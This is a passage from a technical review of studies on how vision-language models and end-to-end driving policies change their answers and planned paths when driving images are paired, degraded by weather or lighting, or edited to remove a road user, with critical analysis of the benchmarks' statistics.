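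Joint accuracy does not distinguish between these explanations. Separating them would require published data with the two correct answers and the model's two answers for every pair. Researchers could then calculate separate flip rates for relevant and irrelevant changes. They could also check whether the repeated answer is the one the model gives most often across unrelated scenes, and whether the model still gives it when the image is blank.

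Tang and colleagues first attributed the gap to "compositional rather than causal reasoning". In a revised version, they more cautiously describe the results as consistent with reliance on superficial patterns, which the figures support better.

### "Decision boundary instability"

Tang and colleagues also sorted the faults in the models' written reasoning into nine categories. One category, "decision boundary instability", covers cases near a critical point where "small input perturbations cause large changes in the chosen action". Their example is an unstable distinction between changing lanes and turning. Logical errors were the most common fault in the two Qwen models they analysed.

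Detecting this kind of instability takes at least two inputs, but the language model trained to assign the categories at scale receives a single image, along with the question, the right answer and the tested model's response. It can detect reasoning that wavers between two options, but not a change in decision from one image to another. It matched the reference labels exactly in only about 65% of test cases, though this was better than GPT-4.1's 48%. The definition also covers correct switches, since a large change of action can be right near a threshold such as the stopping distance.

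### Different answers to the same image

Some of the differences between a model's answers to two similar images may have nothing to do with the images. Chang, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how often VLMs change their answers when only the order of the options changes, in *Probing the Reliability of Driving VLMs*. Their benchmark, FutureVQA, has about 2,700 questions on clips from YouTube driving videos. Five annotators wrote the questions and correct answers, GPT-4o supplied the wrong options, and people checked that only one option was correct.

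FutureVQA mainly tests predictions of what a scene will look like up to 12 seconds later, but in its consistency test the models saw the image each question was about. They answered each question several times, with the four options in a different order each time, and a question counted as correct only if every answer was correct. Accuracy fell for all the models tested.

Guessing would cause much of this drop. A model that knows the answer to a share $k$ of the questions and guesses evenly on the rest will be right on $k+(1-k)/4$ of them in a single trial, and on $k+(1-k)/4^4$ in all four trials. The last column of the table gives the accuracy this predicts over four trials, with $k$ calculated from the single-trial accuracy.

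| Model | One trial | Right in every trial | Predicted from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 79.1% | 69.1% | 72.2% |
| GPT-4o | 76.2% | 66.1% | 68.4% |
| LLaVA-Video | 65.4% | 58.1% | 54.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 55.1% | 33.8% | 40.4% |
| CogVLM 17B | 53.1% | 29.3% | 37.7% |
| LLaVA-NeXT 13B | 41.8% | 18.7% | 22.7% |

The prediction is close for GPT-4o but too high for CogVLM, which must have answered inconsistently on questions where it had partial knowledge. In defining their measures, Chang and colleagues attribute the drop to sensitivity to the order of the options rather than to guessing evenly among them. But when they discuss the results, they attribute most of it to guessing and only fluctuations of about 0.5 to 1.2 percentage points to order sensitivity.

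Shuffling the options alone cannot distinguish a model that guesses at random from one that always picks the first option when unsure. Shuffling puts the right answer first in a quarter of the trials, so both models get the same score. Asking the question several times with the options in the same order would distinguish them, because only the guesser's answers would vary.

Both studies tested Qwen2.5-VL 7B (listed as Qwen 7B in the results for the scene pairs). It kept 87% of its single-trial accuracy when only the order of the options changed, but its joint accuracy on the pairs was only 14% of its single-image accuracy. Random variation therefore probably explains only part of its failure on the pairs, although its answers may be less stable when it chooses the best action than when it answers questions about what is visible.

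Chang and colleagues also fine-tuned two models to describe the coming seconds from past frames, which reduced the inconsistency slightly. Before the training, one model scored 73.5% in a single trial and 63.5% over all trials, a gap of 10.0 points. After it, the scores were 72.3% and 64.0%, a gap of 8.3 points.

### Human consistency

No published study appears to report how consistently people choose actions for such pairs. Tang and colleagues claim that humans can pick out what matters in similar scenes, but their table of results on the pairs includes only models. They could make a first estimate of human consistency from their own labels by counting the pairs in which the two drivers agreed on both images before the arbitrator stepped in. If experienced drivers often disagreed, low joint accuracy would be partly due to unclear questions.

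The closest human results come from a task that had no pairs of similar scenes and no choice of action. Brusnicki, Piccinini and Betz (2026), in *How Well Do Vision-Language Models Understand Sequential Driving Scenes?*, gave people and VLMs the same short sequences of driving images. The questions included whether the car was moving, how fast it was going and whether it was accelerating. Three people who saw the frames side by side scored at most 56%, and five who saw them as an animation scored at most 65%. The best VLM scored 57%. The right answers came from captions in the dataset, so some of the human errors may be disagreements about what counts as "high speed". People therefore cannot be assumed to score near 100% on questions about driving images.

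### What image similarity misses

Pairs from recordings have an advantage over edited images because both scenes really occurred and neither contains traces of inpainting. However, several things usually differ at once. Between two frames taken a second apart, a pedestrian may have stepped off the kerb, the car in front may have braked, and the camera will have moved forward. If a model correctly switches from "drive straight" to "slow down", a single pair cannot show whether it responded to the pedestrian, the brake lights or the larger image of the car ahead.

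The labels are also less certain than they look, because the question about the best action gives neither the car's speed nor its destination. At a junction, turning may be as sensible as driving straight on, and whether the driver needs to brake for a distant obstacle depends on the speed. These omissions matter most for near-duplicates, where a small difference between two scenes has to justify a different answer.

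An embedding measures similarity using the features its network learned to detect, which may not be the ones that matter for driving. In its final layer, ResNet-50 represents an image of the standard input size as a 7 by 7 grid of cells, and Tang and colleagues average over them. A distant pedestrian may affect only a few of the 49 cells, so the similarity of two images can stay above the threshold of 0.9 even if the pedestrian appears in only one of them. Averaging also removes most of the information about position, although a pedestrian in the lane calls for a different action from one on the pavement. Conversely, a change in lighting can produce dissimilar embeddings for two images that call for the same driving decision.

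There is some direct evidence that distance between embeddings is a poor guide to changes that matter for driving. *Task-Aligned Stability Analysis of Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving Hazard Detection* describes an experiment that used CLIP, a network trained to match images with text, to compute embeddings and a hazard score for artificially degraded BDD100K images. The shift in the embedding tracked the change in the hazard score much more closely for some types of degradation than for others. Both measurements came from CLIP, so the experiment does not show how a driving policy's plan would change.

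Work on general images has used stricter filters. *Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024) describes a search for pairs with a similarity above 0.95 in CLIP but below 0.6 in DINOv2, a network trained on images without text. These pairs are almost identical by CLIP's measure but very different by DINOv2's. The search in *Difficult Task Yes but Simple Task No* (2024) kept pairs with a CLIP similarity between 0.96 and 0.99. The upper limit excludes nearly identical images, and the researchers then chose pairs with differences obvious to a person.

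These filters find blind spots efficiently, but failure rates on the resulting pairs are a poor guide to how often a model fails in ordinary use. *un²CLIP* (2025) uses a later version of the CLIP-and-DINOv2 test, with 15 pairs for each of nine kinds of difference, including orientation, number and the presence of a feature. It notes that the pairs were chosen to make the original CLIP fail. For driving, researchers could instead match scenes by their labelled objects, looking for two frames with the same road layout and traffic except for one road user.

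Drive-P2D also has too few pairs for fine comparisons. If its 56 pairs are independent, the 95% confidence interval for joint accuracy is about 13% to 34% for LLaVA 72B and about 5% to 21% for Qwen 72B. If several pairs come from the same drive, the uncertainty is greater. Researchers can build much larger paired tests by creating the differences themselves. *Benchmarking Evidence Sufficiency in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes 20,151 questions from 802 scenes, each asked once with enough visual evidence to answer it and once without, when the model should decline to answer. This changes the visual evidence the model receives but not the underlying scene, so it cannot replace pairs in which the traffic calls for different actions.

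## Changes of weather, light and image quality

Two similar frames from a recording usually differ in several ways at once. Researchers can avoid this by changing only the weather, light or image quality of a single frame. The road and everyone on it should then stay the same, so a different decision must come from the edit. It is harder to tell whether the decision should differ, because bad weather affects both how much a driver can see and how fast it is safe to go.

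### How software adds weather to an image

The simplest edits apply a formula to the pixels. Xie and colleagues made 15 kinds of degraded image this way for their benchmark, DriveBench. To simulate darkness, they lowered the brightness and added the grain that a camera sensor produces in poor light. They simulated rain with blurred streaks, snow with random specks smeared in one direction, and fog with a cloudy pattern blended over the picture. Other edits imitate a stained lens, a dead camera, motion blur and transmission errors.

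Formulas that add rain or fog to an image change less than real weather does. Added rain streaks don't make the road wet, and the drivers in the image haven't slowed down or switched on their headlights. Fog blended over the whole image also fades a pedestrian at 5 m about as much as a building at 200 m, whereas real fog hides distant objects first.

A physical model can correct the last fault. Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026), in *Lost in Fog*, used a model of how fog scatters light. In its usual form, the colour of pixel $x$ becomes

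$$I(x)=J(x)\,e^{-\beta d(x)}+A\left(1-e^{-\beta d(x)}\right),$$

where $J$ is the clear image, $A$ the colour of the fog, $d$ the distance to whatever the pixel shows, and $\beta$ the density of the fog. A visibility of 100 m corresponds to a $\beta$ of about 0.03 per metre. An object 10 m away then keeps 74% of its contrast, and one 50 m away keeps 22%. The method needs a distance for every pixel, and an error in those distances can leave a far-off car too clear or hide a near one.

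Image generators can change the weather in a scene most completely, for example by putting snow on roofs and pavements as well as in the air. Gangisetty and colleagues took fog and rain from the physics-based models of JarvisIR, an image-restoration system, but made snow with Stable Diffusion, which adds noise to a photograph and then redraws it. This may also remove a distant pedestrian or alter a traffic light. Gangisetty and colleagues attribute changed answers to the weather on the grounds that the geometry of the scene stays fixed. For generated snow this is an assumption, and running an object detector on the original and snowy images would partly test it.

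Some edits add relevant information. Xie and colleagues found that GPT-4o tended to answer that the car was "driving fast" when they added motion blur to the images. Blur is normally evidence of speed, so the model may have interpreted the edited image reasonably and still received a lower score.

### DriveBench

DriveBench uses 200 moments from nuScenes recordings, each captured by six cameras. Each image has one clean and 15 degraded versions, for a total of 19,200 frames. In a seventeenth setting, the model receives black images and must answer from the text of the question alone. The main comparison between settings uses 1,261 of the benchmark's 20,498 questions. The rest mention the degradation or ask about it.

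The table gives the percentage of correct answers to one type of question, whether a given road user is going ahead, turning left or turning right. Each model answered 200 of these questions per setting.

| | Clean | Dark | Snow | Fog | Rain | Motion blur | No image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 93.3 | 53.3 | 80.0 | 33.3 | 80.0 | 80.0 | – |
| GPT-4o | 59.0 | 63.5 | 59.0 | 61.0 | 59.5 | 57.5 | 59.5 |
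| Qwen2-VL 7B | 59.0 | 59.0 | 60.0 | 59.5 | 59.0 | 59.5 | 56.5 |
| Qwen2-VL 72B | 60.0 | 60.0 | 58.5 | 59.5 | 61.5 | 59.0 | 23.5 |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 55.0 | 42.5 | 41.5 | 44.0 | 55.0 | 53.5 | 34.5 |
| Phi-3 | 54.5 | 33.0 | 50.0 | 55.0 | 59.0 | 57.5 | 17.5 |

The human figures come from only 15 moments, with 14 right answers on clean images and 5 in fog. People also usually saw different moments in different settings, so that they wouldn't recognise a scene, and some of the gap may be because the moments shown in fog were harder. Even so, the fog clearly removed information that people needed, while most models scored about the same with or without fog.

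This is weak evidence of robustness, because the models had little accuracy to lose. Half of the right answers are "going ahead", and LLaVA-1.5 gave that answer every time. GPT-4o scored only nine points higher than LLaVA-1.5 on clean images, and it did just as well with no image.

Part of the score without images comes from the text of the question, which names the camera and gives the road user's position in the picture. A position near the middle of the front camera's picture, for example, suggests a car going straight on. When Xie and colleagues marked the road user with a red box instead of giving its position, Qwen2-VL 7B scored 56% with clean images and exactly 50% without images.

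Without images, Qwen2-VL 72B and Phi-3 scored far lower than they would have by always giving the same answer. They probably often declined to choose an option, which is sensible when the picture is black. Accuracy counts refusals as errors, so it makes models that invent answers look more robust than models that decline to answer.

Models also kept giving plausible answers to open questions about what the car should do when images were degraded or missing. Another language model, GPT-3.5, graded these answers out of 100 using a written rubric. Xie and colleagues report that GPT-4o averaged 75.8 with clean images, 75.4 with degraded images and 73.2 with no images. Advice to slow down and watch for pedestrians suits almost any street, and the grader relied on short text descriptions of the scene. In one example, Qwen2-VL 72B scored 58 on a clean scene and 81 on a snowy version, where it listed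 a building among the things to notice.

The finding doesn't hold for every model and task. On questions about what the car should notice next, Qwen2-VL 72B scored 49.4 with clean images and 5.6 without images. InternVL2's planning score fell from 53.3 to 34.6.

Many of the models can detect that an image is degraded. When the question mentioned the degradation, GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 13 points in the dark and 9 points in fog, and some models output that the road user's movement couldn't be determined. They rarely gave this answer when the question didn't mention the degradation.

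DriveBench doesn't measure consistency, because it reports average scores for each setting and not the two answers for each pair of images. Qwen2-VL 7B scores nearly the same on clean and foggy images, but many of its answers could still have changed.

### Clear scenes turned into fog, rain and snow

Gangisetty and colleagues made fog, rain and snow versions of 24 clear daytime scenes from BDD100K. They asked six open VLMs the same yes-or-no questions about each original and its edited versions, then compared the answers. The models always chose the most likely next word, so random sampling doesn't explain the changed answers. The table shows the share of pairs in which the answer changed, along with each model's accuracy on 108 unedited images taken in various weather conditions.

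| Model | Accuracy | Changed, overall | Fog | Rain | Snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moondream 2B | 60.1% | 13.4% | 16.7% | 16.0% | 11.6% |
| InternVL3 8B | 75.8% | 27.9% | 30.9% | 31.5% | 28.8% |
| SmolVLM 2.2B | 66.7% | 28.1% | 32.2% | 29.0% | 26.6% |
| LLaVA-OV 8B | 78.3% | 32.6% | 37.3% | 36.3% | 32.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 76.2% | 34.2% | 38.1% | 42.0% | 23.4% |
| PaliGemma 3B | 66.7% | 39.3% | 39.6% | 43.1% | 36.3% |

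The mean change rate is 29.2%. Gangisetty and colleagues take the modest rates as a sign that the models are often insensitive to changes that matter for safety. But their measure counts every change of answer, whether the change was right or wrong, so it can't be interpreted without knowing how often the correct answer changed.

Some of the questions are about whether the driver should turn on the headlights or slow down, and fog may well change the right answer. Others are about traffic lights, vehicles or pedestrians, which fog doesn't remove. Let $c$ be the share of pairs in which the right answer changes and $s$ the share in which the model's answer changes. A model that is always right has $s=c$. If $c$ were 30%, the average model would have changed its answers about as often as a perfect one. If $c$ were 80%, it would have missed most of the changes.

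With only two possible answers, a model gets exactly one image of a pair right if and only if it switches its answer when it shouldn't or fails to switch when it should. The share of such pairs is therefore at least $|s-c|$. Moondream's and PaliGemma's switch rates differ by 25.9 points, so whatever the value of $c$, at least one of the two models must have got exactly one image right in at least about 13% of pairs.

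Gangisetty and colleagues could calculate $c$ with little extra work, because their correct answers come from fixed rules applied to each image's labels, such as its weather and time of day. Changing the label from "clear" to "foggy" and rerunning the rules would give the correct answer for every edited image. The value of $c$ would still be approximate, because the label "foggy" covers both thin and thick fog.

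Other results support the claim that Moondream overlooks relevant changes in the scene. It answered only 36.6% of questions about clear scenes correctly, and it said "yes" too often. A model that already recommends headlights on a clear day does not need to change its answer when fog arrives. Rewording a question without altering its meaning changed about 20% of Moondream's answers, more than the weather did.

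A high change rate does not prove understanding. PaliGemma changed its answers most often, but its accuracy was almost 12 points lower than LLaVA-OV's. InternVL3 and SmolVLM had nearly the same change rate, although InternVL3 was 9 points more accurate. These accuracies were measured on unedited images, so they don't show how many of the answer changes between paired images were correct.

The rates are also rough because all the pairs come from 24 scenes, and answers about the same scene probably tend to change together. The overall rate is not the average of the three weather columns, which is 14.8% for Moondream. The lower rates for snow may be related to the image generator, since the fog and rain images came from a different tool.

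### Image embeddings and hazard scores

A cheaper way to estimate the effect of an edit is to measure how far it moves the image's embedding. *Task-Aligned Stability Analysis of Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving Hazard Detection* tests whether this movement predicts a change in a judgement about danger. The experiment used CLIP to compare each image $x$ with six phrases that describe a hazard, such as "a cyclist in the lane", and five that describe a normal scene. The hazard score is

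$$\Lambda(x)=\max_{h}\,\langle f(x),g(h)\rangle-\max_{n}\,\langle f(x),g(n)\rangle ,$$

where $f$ and $g$ turn images and phrases into embeddings of length 1, $h$ runs over the hazard phrases and $n$ over the normal ones. A positive score counts as a hazard. *Vision and Language* (2026) had proposed a similar score as a warning signal for cars, with a threshold tuned for each type of hazard.

The experiment applied seven kinds of degradation, each at five strengths, to 2,000 BDD100K images. For each edited image $x'$, it recorded the drift of the embedding, $\lVert f(x)-f(x')\rVert$, and the drift of the score, $|\Lambda(x)-\Lambda(x')|$. The table gives the rank correlation between the two drifts, which would be 1 if images with larger embedding drift always had larger score drift.

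| Degradation | Rank correlation | Verdict changed | Hazard lost | Hazard added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | 0.71 | 10.8% | 10.2% | 0.7% |
| Lower resolution | 0.62 | 5.9% | 4.1% | 1.8% |
| Gaussian blur | 0.59 | 16.2% | 13.5% | 2.7% |
| Low light | 0.55 | 15.4% | 12.0% | 3.4% |
| Motion blur | 0.46 | 24.2% | 20.1% | 4.2% |
| Fog | 0.35 | 10.8% | 5.1% | 5.8% |
| Masking part of the image | 0.27 | 17.8% | 2.5% | 15.3% |

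Embedding drift is a fair guide for compression and a poor one for fog and masking. The formula explains why the two can come apart. If the best-matching phrases $h^*$ and $n^*$ stay the same after the edit, the score changes by

$$\Lambda(x')-\Lambda(x)=\langle f(x')-f(x),\;g(h^*)-g(n^*)\rangle .$$

The score changes only when the embedding moves along the direction from the normal phrase to the hazard phrase. An edit that moves the embedding slightly in this direction can reverse the verdict, even though a large move in other directions would not. Under the formula, the score can drift by up to roughly 0.7 to 1.1 times the embedding drift, depending on the phrases. The largest observed score drifts were only about 0.05 to 0.07 times the embedding drift, so nearly all of the movement was in directions that don't affect the score.

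The assumption that the best-matching phrases stay the same often failed. Under motion blur, the leading hazard phrase stayed the same in only 31% of images. When the assumption fails, the score drift still cannot exceed twice the embedding drift, but that limit is too loose to be useful.

For safety, the direction in which verdicts changed matters more than how many changed. Most verdicts that changed under motion blur went from hazard to no hazard, while most that changed under masking went the other way. A changed verdict is not necessarily an error, because the images had no hazard labels and the experiment compared each verdict only with the one for the clean image. The masks covered between 5% and 60% of the picture, and a driver who suddenly lost half the view would be right to treat that as a hazard.

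The flip rates also depend on how many images score close to zero, and a tuned threshold would place different images near the boundary.

### Planned paths

Priyadershi and Frtunikj tested how image changes affect a planned path, which can't be seen from VLM answers. They ran Alpamayo-R1 on 1,996 recorded scenes with and without noise, fog and changes in brightness, using the same random seed for both versions. The middle column shows the average distance between the plans and the path the human driver took.

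| Edit | Distance from the human path | Plans with a difference above 5 m |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.00 m | – |
| Faint noise | 2.01 m | 18.8% |
| Light fog (visibility about 500 m) | 2.06 m | 18.1% |
| Brightness × 1.6 | 2.06 m | 34.7% |
| Dense fog (visibility about 100 m) | 2.09 m | 47.3% |
| Brightness × 0.4 | 2.06 m | 51.7% |
| Heavy noise | 2.30 m | 70.6% |

The average error hardly changed, although many individual plans did. A plan can shift from one side of the human driver's path to the other and remain equally far from it, so a stable average error doesn't show that the plans stayed the same.

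The differences in the last column are less alarming than they look, because each is the square root of the summed squared gaps at all 64 points of the path, which is much larger than the average gap. A difference of 5 m corresponds to an average gap of at most $5/\sqrt{64}$, or about 0.63 m. It therefore doesn't follow that a difference above 5 m is enough to carry a car across several lanes at highway speed, as Priyadershi and Frtunikj claim. Their mean difference over all edits, about 10 m, can't be an average gap either, because two plans that are on average 2.0 m and 2.3 m from the same human path can be at most 4.3 m apart on average.

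Faint noise is a useful baseline because it resembles normal camera grain and should not change the plans. It moved 18.8% of plans past the threshold, slightly more than light fog did, so light fog had no more effect than a harmless disturbance. Dense fog and darkness moved plans far more often, but the figures don't show whether the new plans were slower or faster.

Results from other path-planning models give no stable ranking of weathers. *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (2026) found that snow degraded planning more than fog or brightness changes did. In *RoboDriveVLM* (2025), the strongest snow and the strongest brightness change each raised the average path error from 0.69 m to 0.92 m. As rain became heavier, the path error fell from 0.79 m to 0.75 m, but the collision rate rose from 0.44% to 0.48%. The strength of each edit is a software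 setting, so rain and fog that are both labelled "hard" may not reduce visibility equally.

### Who decides whether a change matters

Dense fog can require a car to change its decision on one road but not on another. Suppose a car takes one second to react and then brakes at 4 m/s². On a motorway at 30 m/s, it needs about 143 m to stop, so it should slow down if visibility is 100 m. In town at 14 m/s, it needs less than 39 m, so the same visibility gives it no reason to slow down. If the model slows down in both scenes, it is right on the motorway, but its response in town may be unnecessary. A modest change in lighting that leaves everything visible does not justify a different decision at either speed.

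The studies differ in what they count as the right answer after the scene changes, often without stating a rule. Xie and colleagues keep the original right answer for their main questions, which makes sense for the movement of another car, since fog doesn't alter where it is going. But fog does limit what a viewer can know, and "I can't tell" might have been a better reply for the human participants who got only 5 of 15 answers right in fog. Priyadershi and Frtunikj measure errors against a path that someone drove in the original weather, so a model that slows down for added fog gets a worse score even though slowing down is right. They accept that some of the extra error may reflect appropriate caution, but argue that the large shifts under heavy noise are too unpredictable to be explained that way.

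Older testing tools such as DeepTest and DeepRoad are based on the assumption that steering should stay nearly the same when rain or fog is added to the scene. This assumption is more reasonable for steering than for speed, because a bend has the same shape in any weather. The night-style filter in the pedestrian study relies on a similar assumption. Simulators can change season and lighting together and still provide the exact position of everything in the scene, but someone still has to decide how cautious the car should be.

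Experienced drivers could supply the missing standard by choosing an action for each image in a pair, given the car's speed. Researchers could then sort the pairs on which the drivers agree into relevant and irrelevant changes. For fog, they could also test the direction of a model's response without knowing the ideal speed. If the fog thickens, nothing else changes and the model plans to go faster, its response is wrong.

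## Removing one road user from a recorded scene

Adding a fog or night filter to a scene often leaves it unclear how much the driving decision should change. Removing a single road user gives a clearer expectation, because the plan should change if that road user was in the car's way and stay the same otherwise. Researchers first ran this test on models that receive a list of road users instead of camera images, because deleting a list entry is much easier than erasing a person from a photograph.

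### Deleting road users from a list

In *Causal Agents*, Roelofs, Sun and colleagues (2022) tested motion forecasting models on recordings from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset. Such a model takes a map and the past positions of all road users, and predicts where one of them will go next. Here the models predicted the path of the self-driving car that made the recording, so each forecast resembles a plan.

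Five people watched each 20-second recording and marked every road user that would influence a human driver in any way. The researchers counted a road user as relevant if at least one of the five had marked it, because deleting a relevant one would have invalidated the test. On average, 13% of the road users in a scene were relevant. Of these, 24% were marked by only one person, so their relevance is disputed.

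Each model outputs six possible paths, and its error is the average distance between the car's real path and the closest of the six. If $e_i$ is the error in scene $i$ before a deletion and $e_i'$ the error after it, the effect over $n$ scenes is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lvert e_i'-e_i\rvert .$$

The absolute change in error matters because increases and decreases can cancel out in an average. When the researchers deleted all irrelevant road users, the average error of one model, MultiPath++, rose only from 0.376 m to 0.395 m, but the average absolute change per scene was 0.141 m. The error fell in 43% of the scenes, and these decreases mostly offset the increases.

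The table gives the effect of each kind of deletion, averaged over six models.

| Deleted road users | Average change in error |
|---|---|
| All relevant ones | 0.145 m |
| All irrelevant ones | 0.131 m |
| Irrelevant ones, as many as there are relevant ones | 0.051 m |
| All stationary ones | 0.089 m |

Deleting all the irrelevant road users changed the error by 25% to 38% of its original size, depending on the model. Irrelevant road users far outnumber relevant ones, so this doesn't show that the models barely distinguish between the two. When the researchers deleted equal numbers of each, deleting the relevant ones had nearly three times the effect.

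Deleting every irrelevant road user also produces emptier roads than the training data usually contains. On one such road, MultiPath++ predicted right turns in the middle of a straight stretch. Roelofs and colleagues suspect that the models, which also had a map, had used other vehicles to infer where the road was. That would be a shortcut, since parked cars usually show where the road runs but don't determine it.

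Randomly deleting each surrounding road user with a 10% chance during training reduced the effect of removing irrelevant ones from 0.226 m to 0.209 m, but raised the model's ordinary error from 0.900 m to 0.948 m. Deleting only stationary road users worked better, with an effect of 0.183 m and an ordinary error of 0.819 m. The researchers then used human labels of about 30,000 scenes to delete only irrelevant road users, which reduced the effect from 0.150 m to 0.138 m. Because the ordinary error also fell, the effect relative to that error barely changed, from 38% to 37%. Increasing the training data from a tenth of the set to all of it reduced the relative effect more, from 37% to 25%.

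Newer models distinguish better between relevant and irrelevant road users. Jost, Paparusso and colleagues (2026), in *Super Agents and Confounders*, repeated the deletions with two of these models, MTR and EDA. Removing irrelevant road users changed the error by 12.7% and 17.0%, while removing relevant ones changed it by 61.7% and 72.7%. They also trained another forecasting model, QEANet, five times with different random seeds and estimated which road users improved its forecasts. The estimates for the five trained copies matched about as often as expected by chance, whereas five runs on a single copy gave consistent results. As in the CARLA experiments described earlier, a result for one trained network may not hold for another.

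### Erasing a pedestrian from a photograph

Yang and colleagues applied the idea to camera images and to models that plan the car's own path. They used nuScenes frames with a pedestrian 5 to 12 m away and close to the strip of road the car would cover, comparison frames with a pedestrian off the road, and 246 scenes from NAVSIM. The edits take five steps:

1. The researchers project the pedestrian's labelled 3D box into the camera image to find her. They found the dataset's 2D boxes unreliable for close, partly hidden pedestrians.
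2. A segmentation model, SAM, traces her outline, which they widen by 9 pixels.
3. An inpainting model, LaMa, fills the area with background. For the one policy that also reads LiDAR, the researchers delete the laser points inside the 3D box.
4. A separate object detector, Faster R-CNN, searches the edited image for her.
5. As a control, the researchers relight the original frame with the pedestrian still in it. They darken it, weaken the colours, add a blue tint and add grain.

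The relighting darkens the image strongly. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, it lowers a mid-grey pixel from 0.5 to about 0.10 and a white pixel from 1 to 0.45, before the tint is applied.

The detector found the pedestrian in 100% of the original images, 8.5% of the images with her removed, and 89.9% of the relit images. It missed her in about a tenth of the relit images because they were darker, so the relighting was not clearly irrelevant in those cases.

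### Comparing removal with relighting

Two displacements summarise the responses. $F$ is the plan displacement between the original frame and the copy without the pedestrian, and $I$ is the displacement between the original and the relit copy. Yang and colleagues divide the average of one by the average of the other:

$$\text{ratio}=\frac{\text{mean of }F}{\text{mean of }I}.$$

Suppose a policy is tested on four scenes with one pedestrian each. Removing the pedestrian shifts its plans by 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 1.7 m, so the mean of $F$ is 0.5 m. Relighting shifts every plan by 1 m, so the mean of $I$ is 1 m and the ratio of the means is 0.5. In the fourth scene, the pedestrian affected the plan more than the lighting did, but the ratio doesn't show this. A policy that responded to pedestrians and ignored lighting would have a ratio far above 1 over scenes where pedestrians matter.

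The table lists the results on the nuScenes frames. LTF and DiffusionDriveV2 are related to DiffusionDrive, and DiffusionDriveV2 is the policy that uses LiDAR. The second column shows how relighting changed the planned speed. The safety gain measures how much seeing the pedestrian improves the plan, on a scale from −1 to 1. The distance column gives the length of the plan divided by the distance the human drove, and the last column gives the collision rates at an input speed of 8 m/s.

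| Policy | Ratio | Speed after relighting | Safety gain | Distance relative to human | Collisions, pedestrian visible / removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 0.23 | +37% | 0.06 | 0.50 | 7.6% / 9.2% |
| LTF | 0.23 | +12% | 0.03 | 0.79 | 9.9% / 10.7% |
| DiffusionDriveV2 | 0.47 | −8% | 0.10 | 0.88 | 3.1% / 6.1% |
| SimLingo | 0.23 | +16% | 0.00 | 2.19 | 40.5% / 36.6% |
| AutoVLA | 0.44 | −0.3% | 0.02 | 1.01 | 32.1% / 29.8% |
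| Alpamayo 1.5 | 0.25 | −2% | 0.01 | 1.13 | 11.2% / 11.2% |

Relighting moved every policy's plans further than removing the pedestrian did. When the researchers kept only the edits that the detector confirmed, the ratios rose to between 0.30 and 0.64, so relighting still had the larger effect.

A ratio below 1 doesn't prove that a policy is more sensitive to light than to people, because the two edits differ greatly in size and the researchers chose how dark to make the image. If the response grew in proportion to the darkening, a filter half as strong would double the ratios and bring DiffusionDriveV2 to 0.94. Running the filter at several strengths would show how much the ratios depend on this choice, as would a second control that erases an irrelevant object of the pedestrian's size, such as a litter bin. Manalu and colleagues avoid choosing a strength by comparing their edits with the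 shift when all the cameras go blank.

The ratio also depends on which scenes the test includes. A perfect policy wouldn't change its plan if we removed a road user the car was never going to approach, so $F$ should be zero in those scenes. Including more of them lowers the ratio, even for a policy that yields whenever it should.

The direction of the response is stronger evidence. DiffusionDrive, SimLingo and LTF planned to go faster after the relighting, and their plans passed 0.24 to 0.47 m closer to the pedestrian. Darkness can justify driving more slowly on the same street, but not faster. DiffusionDrive's original plans were so short that a 37% increase probably still left them shorter than the human's, so its response was unjustified but not necessarily dangerous. DiffusionDriveV2 slowed down and kept more distance, which may have been reasonable caution.

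### Whether seeing the pedestrian makes the plan safer

To calculate the safety gain, Yang and colleagues take the cases in which the plan made without the pedestrian would come within 1 m of her. They compare it with the plan made when she is visible, using four measures:

- $A$ is 1 if the plan avoids touching her and 0 if it doesn't.
- $C$ is the smallest gap between the car and her, in metres, with a maximum of 1.
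- $T$ is the time until the gap first falls below 1 m, as a share of 2.5 seconds.
- $S$ is the average gap over the plan, counting no gap as more than 10 m.

With $\Delta$ for the improvement when she is visible, the gain is

$$\tfrac14\left[\Delta A+\Delta C+\Delta T+\tanh(\Delta S/1\text{ m})\right],$$

where tanh keeps the last term between −1 and 1. Suppose the plan made without her would hit her, coming within 1 m after 1.5 seconds, while the plan made with her in view comes within 1 m after 2 seconds and stops half a metre short. If the average gap grows by 0.5 m, the four terms are 1, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.46, and the gain is 0.54.

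The six policies gained between 0.00 and 0.10 from seeing the pedestrian. Replacing the plan made with the pedestrian visible with the recorded human path gave a gain of 0.57. This is only a rough reference, because the human path differs from a policy's plan for many reasons besides the pedestrian. It may also be too high, since the test gives the policies artificial speeds in some cases while the human path keeps its recorded speed. Even so, a gain near zero means that seeing the pedestrian hardly helped. For DiffusionDrive, seeing the pedestrian turned a collision into a safe pass in 9 cases and a safe pass into a collision in 5. For SimLingo, the counts were 21 and 30. Neither difference is larger than chance could produce.

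In most of the NAVSIM scenes the car was standing still, so a plan that didn't move was usually right. To create more cases that required a reaction, Yang and colleagues also ran the policies with the car's speed input set to 4 or 8 m/s. Across six policies, 246 scenes and three speeds, the plan made without the pedestrian came within 1 m of her in 787 cases. The researchers counted a response as genuine avoidance if her presence shifted the plan by at least 0.5 m and increased the average gap by at least 0.5 m. At the recorded speed, the shift also had to exceed the one caused by relighting. Only 15 of the 787 cases (1.9%) qualified.

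The thresholds don't explain the low count. A car that brakes at a constant rate $a$ is $\tfrac12at^2$ behind its unbraked position after time $t$. This distance averages $aT^2/6$ over a plan of length $T$. For a 2.5-second plan, an average of 0.5 m corresponds to braking at about 0.5 m/s², far gentler than the 4 m/s² of an ordinary firm stop. If the road user stands straight ahead, braking that gently would also widen the average gap by about 0.5 m.

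The artificial speeds are a bigger problem. Only 53 cases used the recorded speed, and one of them was a genuine avoidance. The rate is again 1.9%, but with so few cases the true rate could be as high as about 10%. In most of the other 734 cases, the speed input contradicted the recording. A policy that reads one image can't detect this, but AutoVLA and Alpamayo 1.5 read several successive frames, in which a stationary car's surroundings barely move. The contradiction may partly explain why they failed to react in these cases.

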